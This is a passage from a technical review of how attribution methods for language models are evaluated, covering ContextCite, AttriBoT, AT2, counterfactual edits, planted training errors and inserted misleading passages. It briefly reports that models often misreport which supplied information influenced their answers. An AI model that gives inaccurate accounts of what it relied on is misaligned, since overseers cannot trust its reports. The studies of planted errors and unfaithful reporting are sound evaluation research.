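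ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, usually treats each sentence of the supplied text as a source. It samples a response $\hat{y}$ from the full prompt and holds it fixed. It then creates shortened prompts by keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability, and uses forced decoding to find the probability of $\hat{y}$ after each one. Let $v_i$ be 1 if a shortened prompt contains sentence $i$ and 0 if it does not, and let $p_v$ be the resulting probability of the response. ContextCite fits the linear model

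$$\log \frac{p_v}{1-p_v} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and reports the weight $w_i$ as the sentence's attribution score. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the response, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Suppose that $b$ is −3, two sentences have weights of 4 and 2, and all other weights are zero. The fitted model then predicts a probability of 0.95 with both sentences, 0.73 without the second, 0.27 without the first and 0.05 without either.

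The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite needed 32 shortened prompts to score 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would take 99 runs.

Random removal also catches some redundancy that leave-one-out misses. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response has probability 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if both are gone. Leave-one-out scores each sentence zero. Random removal drops both sentences a quarter of the time, and the linear fit (ignoring the penalty) gives each a weight of 2.2.

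Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider whether answers are correct only when they apply the scores. In one case, they gave Llama-3-8B its own answer and the highest-scoring sources, and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model's replies distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than when it was given all the supplied text. A source that led to a wrong answer often fails to support it, so an output target helps expose the error. A reference target would not work here, because a user checking an answer doesn't already know the correct one.

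In the other application, the model answered again using only the highest-scoring sources, and its answers came closer to the reference answers on average. If the first answer was wrong, this procedure keeps the sentences that led to the error. The average improvement suggests that the benefit of removing distracting text usually outweighed that risk.

### AttriBoT and learned attention scores

AttriBoT, the method of Liu and colleagues, estimates leave-one-out scores for the responses of large models such as Llama 3.1 70B. To save time, it reuses calculations for the unchanged start of each prompt, scores whole paragraphs first and then the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and can have a smaller model do some or all of the scoring. Together these steps can make attribution over 300 times faster.

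The smaller model force-decodes the large model's response, which it might never have written itself. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, an 8-billion-parameter model's scores still correlated at 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter model's scores correlated at 0.88. Forced decoding of another model's text therefore need not distort attribution much, at least when the two models are closely related. Human-written references may differ more from what the model would write.

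Liu and colleagues mainly test whether AttriBoT finds the sources with unusually high exact leave-one-out scores for the same response, which requires no evidence labels. They also compare AttriBoT with HotpotQA's human annotations, which mark the sentences that support the dataset's answers. A 300-fold speed-up lowered agreement with the annotations by only 10%, and the shortcuts preserved this agreement better than agreement with the large model's own scores. A method can apparently lose information about a particular model and still find the sentences that people consider relevant. If the model's answer differs from the dataset's, the annotations also mark evidence for a different completion from the one the model produced.

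The attention-based method, AT2, comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. A language model has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights, and some heads are much more informative than others. AT2 learns a coefficient $\theta_h$ for each head and gives source $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,i}$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the generated text. To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random sources from a set of training prompts and measures how the probability of the model's text changes. It can then score new responses without any removals. Its two measures of attribution quality, the log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score, both use the generated text and require no evidence labels.

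Because AT2 relies on attention weights, it gives a passage the same score for any one-token answer, such as 1912 or 1921 in the museum example. An evaluator who wants to know which passages favour the reference answer over the output would do better to use ContextCite or leave-one-out.

### Rescoring the response or letting the model answer again

After removing a source, an evaluator can rescore the original response or let the model answer again, and the two tests can disagree. Suppose one passage says that a museum was "inaugurated in 1921" and another says it "opened in 1921". The model repeats the first wording with a probability of 0.60. Without the first passage, that probability falls to 0.05 because the model usually writes "opened in 1921" instead. Rescoring shows a large drop in log-probability (2.48 nats), although the model's new answer usually gives the same year.

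Letting the model answer again would show that the year hasn't changed, but this test can miss smaller effects. If removing a passage lowers the probability of an answer from 0.95 to 0.55, a model that always picks the most likely token still gives the same answer. Rescoring the original answer shows a drop of 0.55 in its log-probability (natural log). With random sampling, the answer can also change by chance.

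*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to the same attributions. Its method, ESCI, is for models that return text but no probabilities. It learns from a model's past prompts and responses which sentences tend to go together, then trains a small network to pick the prompt sentences behind a chosen output sentence. In the main faithfulness test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts.

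For each attribution, Rezaee and colleagues measured how well the original output sentence survived when the prompt contained only the selected facts, and again when it contained everything else. The result is the first value minus the second, so higher is better. They measured survival in three ways:

- Entailment: the model writes a new biography, and a classifier judges whether it entails the original sentence.
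- Text similarity: the model writes a new biography, and an embedding model compares the original sentence with the closest new one.
- Rescoring: forced decoding gives the log-probability of the original sentence, rescaled so that the full prompt scores 1 and an empty prompt scores 0.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. Like ContextCite, LIME fits a linear model to the effects of changing the prompt, which are judged here from the text alone.

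| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Text similarity | Rescoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the output sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Ratings by Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Ratings by Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

Simple word matching ranked first under rescoring, but under entailment it ranked only sixth of the eight methods in the full comparison. Rescoring favours a method that looks for repeated words, because names and dates in the prompt make a sentence that repeats them much more likely. All three measures score the model's own sentence, so the change in rank comes from the test rather than from the use of a reference answer.

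Rezaee and colleagues consider entailment the best of the three measures, partly because rescoring favours attribution methods that use the same log-probabilities. This advantage does not fully explain why such methods do well, since a version of LIME fitted to log-probabilities scored 0.149 under entailment, still ahead of ESCI.

The entailment measure also has a weakness. The classifier can judge a new text to be neutral, meaning that it neither entails nor contradicts the original sentence, but Rezaee and colleagues discard the neutral probability and rescale the other two to sum to 1. Suppose a new biography leaves out someone's birthplace, and the classifier gives 98% to neutral and 1% each to entailment and contradiction. The measure then gives 0.5, as if half the claim had survived. This may help explain why removing the word-matched facts left an entailment score of 0.54 but a rescoring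 value of only 0.20. Rezaee and colleagues offer another explanation, that models can fill gaps from memory.

Text similarity recognises many paraphrases but can miss a change in one important detail. "The museum opened in 1912" and "The museum opened in 1921" would probably get similar embeddings, even though the answer has changed.

### Editing the prompt until the output flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace important words instead of deleting them, because deletion can leave unnatural text. They test models that classify film reviews or news articles. The target is contrastive, meaning that an attribution method ranks the words by how much they favour the model's predicted label over its second most likely label.

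The evaluator masks the top 10% of tokens, and a second language model fills the gaps with text intended to produce the second label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the evaluator masks another 10%, up to a limit of half the text. The best attribution method is the one that needs the fewest changes. The test uses neither correct answers nor evidence labels, so it works equally well for wrong predictions.

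For an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, deleting the top-ranked words from film reviews made 20% to 81% of the inputs abnormal, depending on the attribution method. An input counted as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original reviews. Replacing the words with other text made 1% to 11% of the inputs abnormal. For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the reviews, the share was below 3% whether the words were deleted or replaced. ContextCite drops whole sentences, which should disturb the text less than dropping single words, though a remaining sentence may refer to something that was removed.

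On film reviews with the fine-tuned model and one of the editing models, a simple gradient method required changing 33.5% of tokens on average, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. With the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41.4% for the same gradient method and 44.8% for a random ranking. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random ranking for the instruction-tuned model.

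A flipped prediction shows that new words in those positions can change the output, but not that the old words produced it. In the museum example, an editor could flip the answer from 1912 by replacing an irrelevant sentence with "The museum opened in 1921", which adds evidence without identifying where 1912 came from. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model, and they have not tested the procedure on question answering.

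### Accuracy in place of likelihood

Trinh and colleagues, who pair output targets with accuracy against the dataset's answer, also let the model answer again. They measure accuracy under four conditions: with no documents ($A_0$), with all documents ($A_{\text{all}}$), with only the $k$ highest-ranked passages ($A_{\text{top}}$), and with all documents except those passages ($A_{\text{rest}}$). Sufficiency is the share of the documents' benefit that the top passages provide alone, and necessity is the share lost without them:

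$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{top}} - A_0}{A_{\text{all}} - A_0}, \qquad \text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{rest}}}{A_{\text{all}} - A_0}$$

The combined score is the square root of the product of sufficiency and necessity. For example, suppose accuracy is 40% with no documents, 60% with all of them, 55% with only the top passages and 48% without those passages. Sufficiency is (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 0.75, and necessity is (60 − 48)/(60 − 40), or 0.60, so the combined score is about 0.67.

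The benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. The table shows sufficiency, necessity and the combined score for the top three passages. TokenShapley compares the model's internal representations of the response and the documents. TracLLM repeatedly splits the documents in half and keeps the most promising parts.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
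|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.63 / 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.67 / 0.35 / 0.49 | 0.78 / 0.19 / 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.30 / 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.40 / 0.53 | 0.84 / 0.24 / 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.50 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.33 / 0.42 | 0.78 / 0.24 / 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.75 / 0.38 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.49 / 0.65 | 1.00 / 0.44 / 0.66 |

Necessity is usually lower than sufficiency, probably because the passages overlap. For Qwen3 32B, the passage that TracLLM ranked first recovered 86% of the benefit on its own, but removing it lost only 25%. The top three passages make up half of the supplied text, so even a random selection might do fairly well. Trinh and colleagues' comparison of these scores has no random baseline.

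TracLLM had the highest combined score in seven of nine comparisons across one, two and three top passages. Trinh and colleagues point out that likelihood-based tests favour methods built on similar calculations, but their own test may favour TracLLM in the same way. One part of TracLLM's score measures how much a passage raises the probability of the response when it is the only passage in the prompt, which closely resembles the sufficiency test.

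Some of the likelihood results are also puzzling. Exact leave-one-out, which AttriBoT approximates, always finds the single source whose removal lowers the response's log-probability most. Yet with Llama on TyDi QA, removing ContextCite's top source lowered it by 64.2 on average, while removing AttriBoT's lowered it by only 38.9. Either AttriBoT's approximation was much less accurate there, or the two methods were tested on different responses or under different conditions.

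### When the model already knows the answer

A passage can fully support an answer and still score near zero if the model already learned the fact in training. Suppose the model had not learned the fact, and the passage raises the answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.95. The passage's leave-one-out score is 2.25. If the model had learned the fact, the passage might raise the probability only from 0.93 to 0.95, for a score of 0.02. ContextCite's random removals don't solve this problem, because they can't remove what the model learned in training.

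Trinh and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning each model on the collection from which half of the passages came. Accuracy without any documents rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen model. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM fell after fine-tuning, while TokenShapley's barely changed. Trinh and colleagues also compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning, using a measure of overlap that equals 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top places. The overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

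They consider this a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its place whether or not the model also knows the fact. But if attribution means influence, a low score is correct, because removing the passage would hardly change the answer. A low score then doesn't mean that the passage fails to support the answer. Fine-tuning also produces a different model, which may rely on different passages.

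The target of the explanation is each model's own response, and many of these responses probably changed too. Llama's accuracy without documents rose by 34 points, so at least 34% of its answers in that condition changed. Some of the disagreement between rankings could therefore come from explaining different answers. Scoring one fixed answer on both models would separate this effect from the effect of what the model knows.

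Trinh and colleagues then tried to use the attribution scores to tell which passages contained facts from the fine-tuning data. They assumed that a relevant passage with little effect must repeat something the model already knows. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is unsurprising, since a passage can also have little effect if it is unhelpful or if another passage repeats it.

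### Misleading passages in an accuracy test

In the museum example, an accuracy test penalises a method for finding passage B, the cause of the error. The table shows how this penalty affects Trinh and colleagues' score, assuming the model also answers wrongly without either passage. Each value is what this question adds to the score's numerator when a method ranks that passage first.

| Passage ranked first | Added to sufficiency | Added to necessity |
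|---|---|---|
| A, which gives the correct year | 1 | 0 |
| B, which led to the answer 1912 | 0 | −1 |

Necessity can never reward a method on a question the model got wrong, because accuracy on that question can't fall any lower.

Over many questions, the combined score can hide this penalty. Suppose accuracy is 40% with no documents and 60% with all of them, and a method selects mostly misleading passages. Accuracy is 35% with only those passages and 72% with them removed. Sufficiency is then −0.25 and necessity is −0.60, but their product is positive, so the combined score is 0.39, slightly higher than ContextCite's score for Qwen3 32B. All the values Trinh and colleagues report are positive, so their results don't have this problem, but anyone who uses the formula should check sufficiency and necessity separately.

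The signs also reverse if the documents lower accuracy overall. If accuracy is 60% with no documents and 50% with all of them, both fractions have a negative denominator, so passages that lower accuracy get positive scores. An accuracy-based test can therefore credit misleading passages in aggregate, but only because the denominator is negative.

Misleading passages are probably rare in this benchmark. Trinh and colleagues searched for passages using both the question and the correct answer, then had GPT-4o rate their relevance and kept the best. Misleading passages should matter more when the documents come from an ordinary search, which might return outdated pages or articles about a different museum.

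Changing the test in this way doesn't show what would happen if the attribution methods explained the reference answer instead. Trinh and colleagues' experiments and the main tests of ContextCite, AttriBoT and AT2 all lack this comparison. Running it would take fairly little compute. ContextCite already processes 32 or more shortened prompts for each response, and an evaluator could score the reference answer after each of the same prompts. The model could reuse most of its calculations, since only the completion would differ.

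### Scoring the answer and its citation together

Some systems cite their own evidence, so an evaluator can check the answer and the citation together. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,897 questions about PDF documents, which averaged about 41 pages, to 20 models that read both text and images. The models had to answer and mark the part of the page that supports each statement.

To pass, a response must have an answer that a judge model rates at least 4 out of 5 for agreement with the reference answer. Its citations must also either cover at least 60% of the crucial evidence or get at least 4 out of 5 from the judge for supporting the answer. To find the crucial evidence, Ma and colleagues hid one item of evidence at a time and checked whether a strong model could still answer correctly. They dropped questions for which no single item was essential.

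| Model | Answer score | Share with both answer and evidence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |

Ma and colleagues broke down the failures for some models. Between 34.8% and 51.7% of failures had a correct answer but cited the wrong page or the wrong item on the right page. Another 1.0% to 5.0% had a correct answer and the right item but a badly drawn box. The rest were wrong answers. The share with a correct answer must be higher for Qwen3.6-Plus. Given its average answer score, at most about 35% of its answers could be below the pass mark if the judge gave whole-number scores, yet 82.5% of its responses failed. At least 57% of its failures therefore had an acceptable answer.

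Ma and colleagues removed questions that one large model could answer without the documents, so most correct answers probably depended on the right page. A model that cited the wrong page may still have read the right one. CiteVQA therefore tests whether the cited evidence supports the answer, not which evidence influenced it.

Joint scoring avoids one mismatch, because evidence counts only when the model's answer agrees with the reference answer that the labels are based on. But the score contains no information about the sources of wrong answers. A model that misreads a table and cites that table gets zero, the same as a model that answers wrongly and cites an unrelated page.

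## Evaluation designs that match the target to the evidence labels

Evidence labels are useful only if they concern the same answer as the target. An evaluator can drop the questions the model got wrong, or plant the cause of an error so that the labels fit the wrong answer. The evaluator can also derive new labels from the model's behaviour, or move existing labels onto its output, as PECoRe does for translations. All of these designs lose data or require extra computation, and some replace natural errors with artificial ones.

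### Keeping only correct answers

If the model's answer matches the dataset's, labels made for the reference answer also apply to the output. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps only these matching cases for part of its comparison with human-marked evidence. Its method traces the answers of models that process text, images, audio and video. It sums the attention, across the last third of the model's layers, from the answer's tokens to each passage, image or second of recording.

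One of Yan and colleagues' tests has 400 questions about long documents. Each comes with about ten text passages and five images, and the dataset marks about 19% of these items as evidence. Because the models write long answers, the researchers had another language model grade them against the reference answer. An answer was fully correct only if it contained every fact the reference required.

| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Questions left after filtering |
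|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 23.8% | 43.0% | 33.2% | 89 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 50.5% | 35.3% | 14.2% | 202 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 54.0% | 32.8% | 13.2% | 216 |

For Qwen2.5-Omni, OmniTrace's top-ranked item was labeled as evidence on 70% of all questions and on 90% of those with a fully correct answer, which implies about 64% on the rest. The attribution method did not change, so the filter alone raised the score by 20 points. Some of the increase probably comes from removing answers that the labels did not fit. But the questions that pass the filter may also be easier to trace, since a passage that stands out helps both the model and the attribution method. Similarly, *Citation Failure* (2025) found that when 18 models cited their own evidence, their citations were consistently better on questions they had answered correctly.

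The filter removes more than three quarters of the questions for Qwen2.5-Omni, leaving 89. At that size, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The filter also discards partly correct answers, many of which may contain correct sentences with clear evidence. An evaluator could keep those sentences, but someone would have to grade each one and decide which evidence labels apply to it.

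Filtering also means that each model is tested on a different set of questions. The 89 questions for Qwen2.5-Omni and the 216 for Qwen3-Omni might not overlap at all, since they add up to fewer than 400. OmniTrace's top item carried a label for 90% of each model's correct answers, but those answers were to different sets of questions. An evaluator could use only the questions that all three models answered correctly. At most 89 would remain, and only about 26 if each model's successes were independent of the others'. The real number is probably higher because models tend to answer the same easy questions correctly, but those questions would then make up most of the shared set.

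### Right answers that rest on another source

A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the labelled source. Zhou and colleagues provide a way to estimate how often a model would have answered correctly anyway when the source is a suggestion in the user's message. They gave Qwen3-8B trivia questions in which the user suggested the correct answer as an uncertain guess. They could establish what the model would answer alone for 462 questions, and with the suggestion it answered 427 of these correctly. For 334 of the 427, it usually gave the right answer without the suggestion too. The suggestion made the difference in only the other 93, or 22%.

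Filtering for correct answers would keep all 427 questions. If the suggestion were labeled as the evidence, a method that correctly found that the suggestion had little influence would be penalized on 78% of these questions.

A stricter filter keeps only questions that the model answers correctly with the source and incorrectly without it. In this example, it would leave 93 of the 462 questions. FTRACE's filter for newly learned facts does something similar with training data. If the prompt contains several passages, the evaluator must also remove each one separately, because failing without any documents shows only that the model needed something in them.

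For their main results, Yan and colleagues use each model's own response, whether or not it was correct, rather than relying on the filter. They hold the response fixed, blank out some of the items and measure the fall in log-probability. For Qwen2.5-Omni, hiding OmniTrace's top two items lowered the log-probability by 0.35 per token more than hiding two random items. Hiding the human-marked items lowered it by 0.21 per token more than hiding the same number of random ones. For MiniCPM-o, the corresponding differences were 0.11 for OmniTrace's items and 0.33 for the human-marked items. The comparison is rough because the number of human-marked items varies, but it suggests that the same labels can identify influential items well for one model and poorly for another.

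### Planting the cause of an error

Keeping only correct answers makes it impossible to test whether a method can explain errors. In DATE-LM's factual task, Jiao and colleagues create errors with a known cause. They chose 20 pairs of entities, such as Italy and Canada. For each pair, they collected training examples whose correct answer was the first entity, then changed the answer to the second entity in half of them. For example, they changed the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, to Canada. Adding 3,000 unrelated examples brought the training set to 5,473.

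The test uses held-out questions with the same correct answers. For example, a model that has learned the substitution answers "Canada" instead of "Italy" when asked where Pietro Ferrero died. Jiao and colleagues asked each question five times and kept only those where the model gave the planted answer every time, which removes most answers that came up by chance. The model's output is then the same false answer that the altered examples teach, so the target and the labels match.

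The next table shows how often the models gave the planted and true answers, with and without training on the examples about the chosen entities.

| Model | Planted answer, without training | Planted answer, with training | True answer, without training | True answer, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 2.3% | 9.1% | 24.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% | 13.6% | 51.2% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 43.6% | 85.5% | 37.2% |

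The smaller models seldom learned the false answers, so most test questions were dropped. But the planted data clearly caused most of the false answers that remained, especially for Llama-3.1-8B. The labels are therefore more credible than those in DATE-LM's test on JailbreakBench, where Pythia-1b gave unsafe responses nearly as often without the planted examples as with them.

Jiao and colleagues also removed each method's top ten examples per entity, retrained the models and asked the same questions again. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Representation similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts and does not estimate influence.

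| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank | Planted answers after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 0.826 | 27.3% |
| Representation similarity | 0.625 | 0.965 | 20.2% |
| Grad Dot | 0.226 | 0.303 | 32.5% |
| Grad Sim | 0.626 | 0.970 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.491 | 0.991 | 23.0% |

BM25 led on the real facts in FTRACE, but it doesn't lead here. Grad Sim and representation similarity score almost equally against the labels, but removing the examples Grad Sim chose nearly eliminated the planted answers, while removing those chosen by representation similarity left a fifth of them. The altered examples caused the errors as a group, but the labels don't show which of them mattered most, so an evaluator who wants to know that still needs a removal test.

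The retraining results don't include a comparison with removing random examples. The original model gave the planted answer five times out of five on every question, so the rate started at 100% and some of the fall might have occurred after any retraining. This doesn't explain the differences between methods.

The same design works for passages in a prompt. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted passages that led a model to a chosen false answer, then checked whether attribution methods could find them in a long context. On one set of questions, TracLLM found 89% of the inserted passages. Leave-one-out found only 24%, because any one of the five passages inserted for each question was usually enough to produce the false answer.

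Even here, some labels can be wrong. On another set of questions, the false answer appeared in 68% of outputs with the inserted passages and in 17% without them, so up to a quarter of the false answers might have appeared anyway. An evaluator can reduce this problem by asking each question without the inserted passages and dropping the questions where the model still gives the false answer. When Wang and colleagues removed the passages that TracLLM had identified, the false answer appeared in 19% of outputs, close to the 17% with nothing inserted.

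Planted errors may also be easier to trace than natural ones, because they have a clear source. In the TrackStar study, fewer than 30% of the model's wrong answers had a retrieved passage that stated the answer. A method could do well on planted errors but poorly on answers that a model guessed from partial information.

### Measuring influence separately for each answer

Zhou and colleagues derive a new label from each response with the four-answer removal test described earlier, so they need neither a correct answer nor a planted error.

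Two of their examples show how these labels differ from evidence labels. In one, a user wrongly suggests that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the television series *Dallas*, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B agrees. Without the suggestion, it correctly answers "Bobby Ewing" all four times, so the suggestion was influential. In the other, a user correctly suggests that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model answers "32" with the suggestion and all four times without it, so the suggestion was not influential. Evidence labels for the correct answers would instead mark the Monopoly suggestion and not the one about *Dallas*.

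Zhou and colleagues use their labels to test whether models accurately report what they relied on. Models must end each response by naming any supplied information that their answer depends on. They are scored on balanced accuracy, which averages how often they name information that was influential and how often they leave out information that was not. On questions with user suggestions, eleven leading models scored between 0.50, which is the score for guessing, and 0.66. GPT-5 named the suggestion in 16% of the cases where the suggestion was influential. GPT-5 mini did so in 71%, but it also named the suggestion in 65% of the cases where the suggestion was not influential.

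A simple rule, which assumes that a suggestion influenced every answer that agrees with it, can look better than any of these models. Its balanced accuracy is between 0.76 and 0.89 in tests with three smaller open models. The rule works because a model seldom gives the wrong answer that was suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. Among answers that agree with the suggestion, the rule scores 0.50 because it labels them all as influenced, so Zhou and colleagues report those answers separately. Fine-tuning on corrected statements raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 0.49 to 0.77, so the model had learned more than how to check for agreement. Tests of attribution methods could use the same split, since a method that only matches the words of an answer to its sources should also do well until it has to separate influential matches from irrelevant ones.

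Four new answers give a reliable label only if removing the source has a clear effect. If the model gives the same answer half the time without the source, the source has a 31% chance of counting as influential, a 31% chance of counting as non-influential and a 38% chance of going unscored. Such cases seem to have been rare in this study, since only about 1% to 6% of the suggestions went unscored. When Zhou and colleagues simulated drawing the four answers again, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. Their questions have short answers, though, and longer answers would probably vary more.

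The evaluator must also decide when two answers are the same. In one example, the question was what "keep fallin' on my head" in a song. The model answered "raindrops" when the user suggested it. Without the suggestion, it answered "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The language model that compared the answers did not accept "rain" as a match, so the suggestion counted as influential even though the model answering the question evidently knew the song. In a sample of 100 errors by the fine-tuned model, human annotators questioned eight of the influence labels, mostly because of matching problems like this one.

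The definition excludes some kinds of influence. A suggestion counts as non-influential if it makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, or if it changes the answer to one it didn't suggest, for example by prompting the model to correct the user.

The compute required grows with the number of sources. For a document question with 15 sources, four new answers per source would mean generating 60 extra answers. Leave-one-out would take 16 runs to rescore the original answer, and each run would need less compute because the model does not generate text. New influence labels are therefore most practical when there are few sources, such as a user's suggestion or a handful of search results.

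### Reporting both targets

An evaluator can also attribute both the reference answer and the model's output, and report results separately for cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. When the model is right, the two targets mean the same thing, so their scores can differ only because of wording or length. When it is wrong, the difference also reflects the change of answer. Evidence labels suit the reference target in both groups, but the output target needs a removal test when the model is wrong. Scoring the second target takes little extra compute with leave-one-out or ContextCite, and subtracting one set of scores from the other gives the scores for a contrastive target.

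Splitting the results also helps distinguish a better attribution method from a more accurate model. If OmniTrace's rates of 90% and 64% stayed the same but Qwen2.5-Omni answered 54% of questions correctly, the overall figure would rise from 70% to 78%.

Studies of models that cite their own evidence already report some of this information. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) gives separate scores for the answer, the cited lines, and both together. It also runs each question with two prompts that differ by one sentence. One prompt asks only for an answer and the other also asks for the supporting lines, which shows whether asking for citations changes the answers. When Yan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Omni to cite its evidence, its accuracy on video questions fell from 72.3% to 55.3%. Many of the cited answers therefore differed from the original ones, so comparing those citations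 with attributions of the original answers would mix two sets of targets.

### What a study should state

Readers can judge whether the target and the labels match if a study states:

- the text that the attribution method explains, the text that the metric scores, and whether each comes from the dataset or the model
- the prompt and decoding settings, including the temperature and the number of samples
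- the model's accuracy on the test questions and the grading method
- any filtering, with the number of questions left for each model
- who or what assigned the evidence labels, and for which answer.

The next table applies this list to DATE-LM's factual task.

| Item | What Jiao and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Target | The planted false answer, which the model also gave |
| Decoding | Five runs per question, with no temperature in the task description |
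| Accuracy | True answers on 29.3%, 57.0% and 37.2% of questions for the three models, by exact match |
| Filtering | Only questions with the planted answer in all five runs, with no count of those left |
| Labels | The training examples that the researchers altered |

The target and labels match, but the missing count affects how far the scores can be trusted. The training set has 2,473 examples about the chosen entities, which are 90% of the total, so there should be about 275 test questions. Pythia-1b gave the planted answer on an average of 9.1% of them, or about 25, so it can't have given that answer in all five runs on more than about 25 questions. For Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, the limits are about 37 and 120.

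For Pythia-1b, Grad Sim had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.836 and BM25 had 0.771. With 25 questions, moving the first labelled example from second place to first on one question raises the mean by 0.02, so four such changes would put BM25 ahead. Fewer changes would be needed if there were fewer questions. The order of the methods on Pythia-1b is therefore weak evidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap between Grad Sim's 0.970 and Grad Dot's 0.303 is much too large to depend on a few questions, unless the filter left far fewer than 120.
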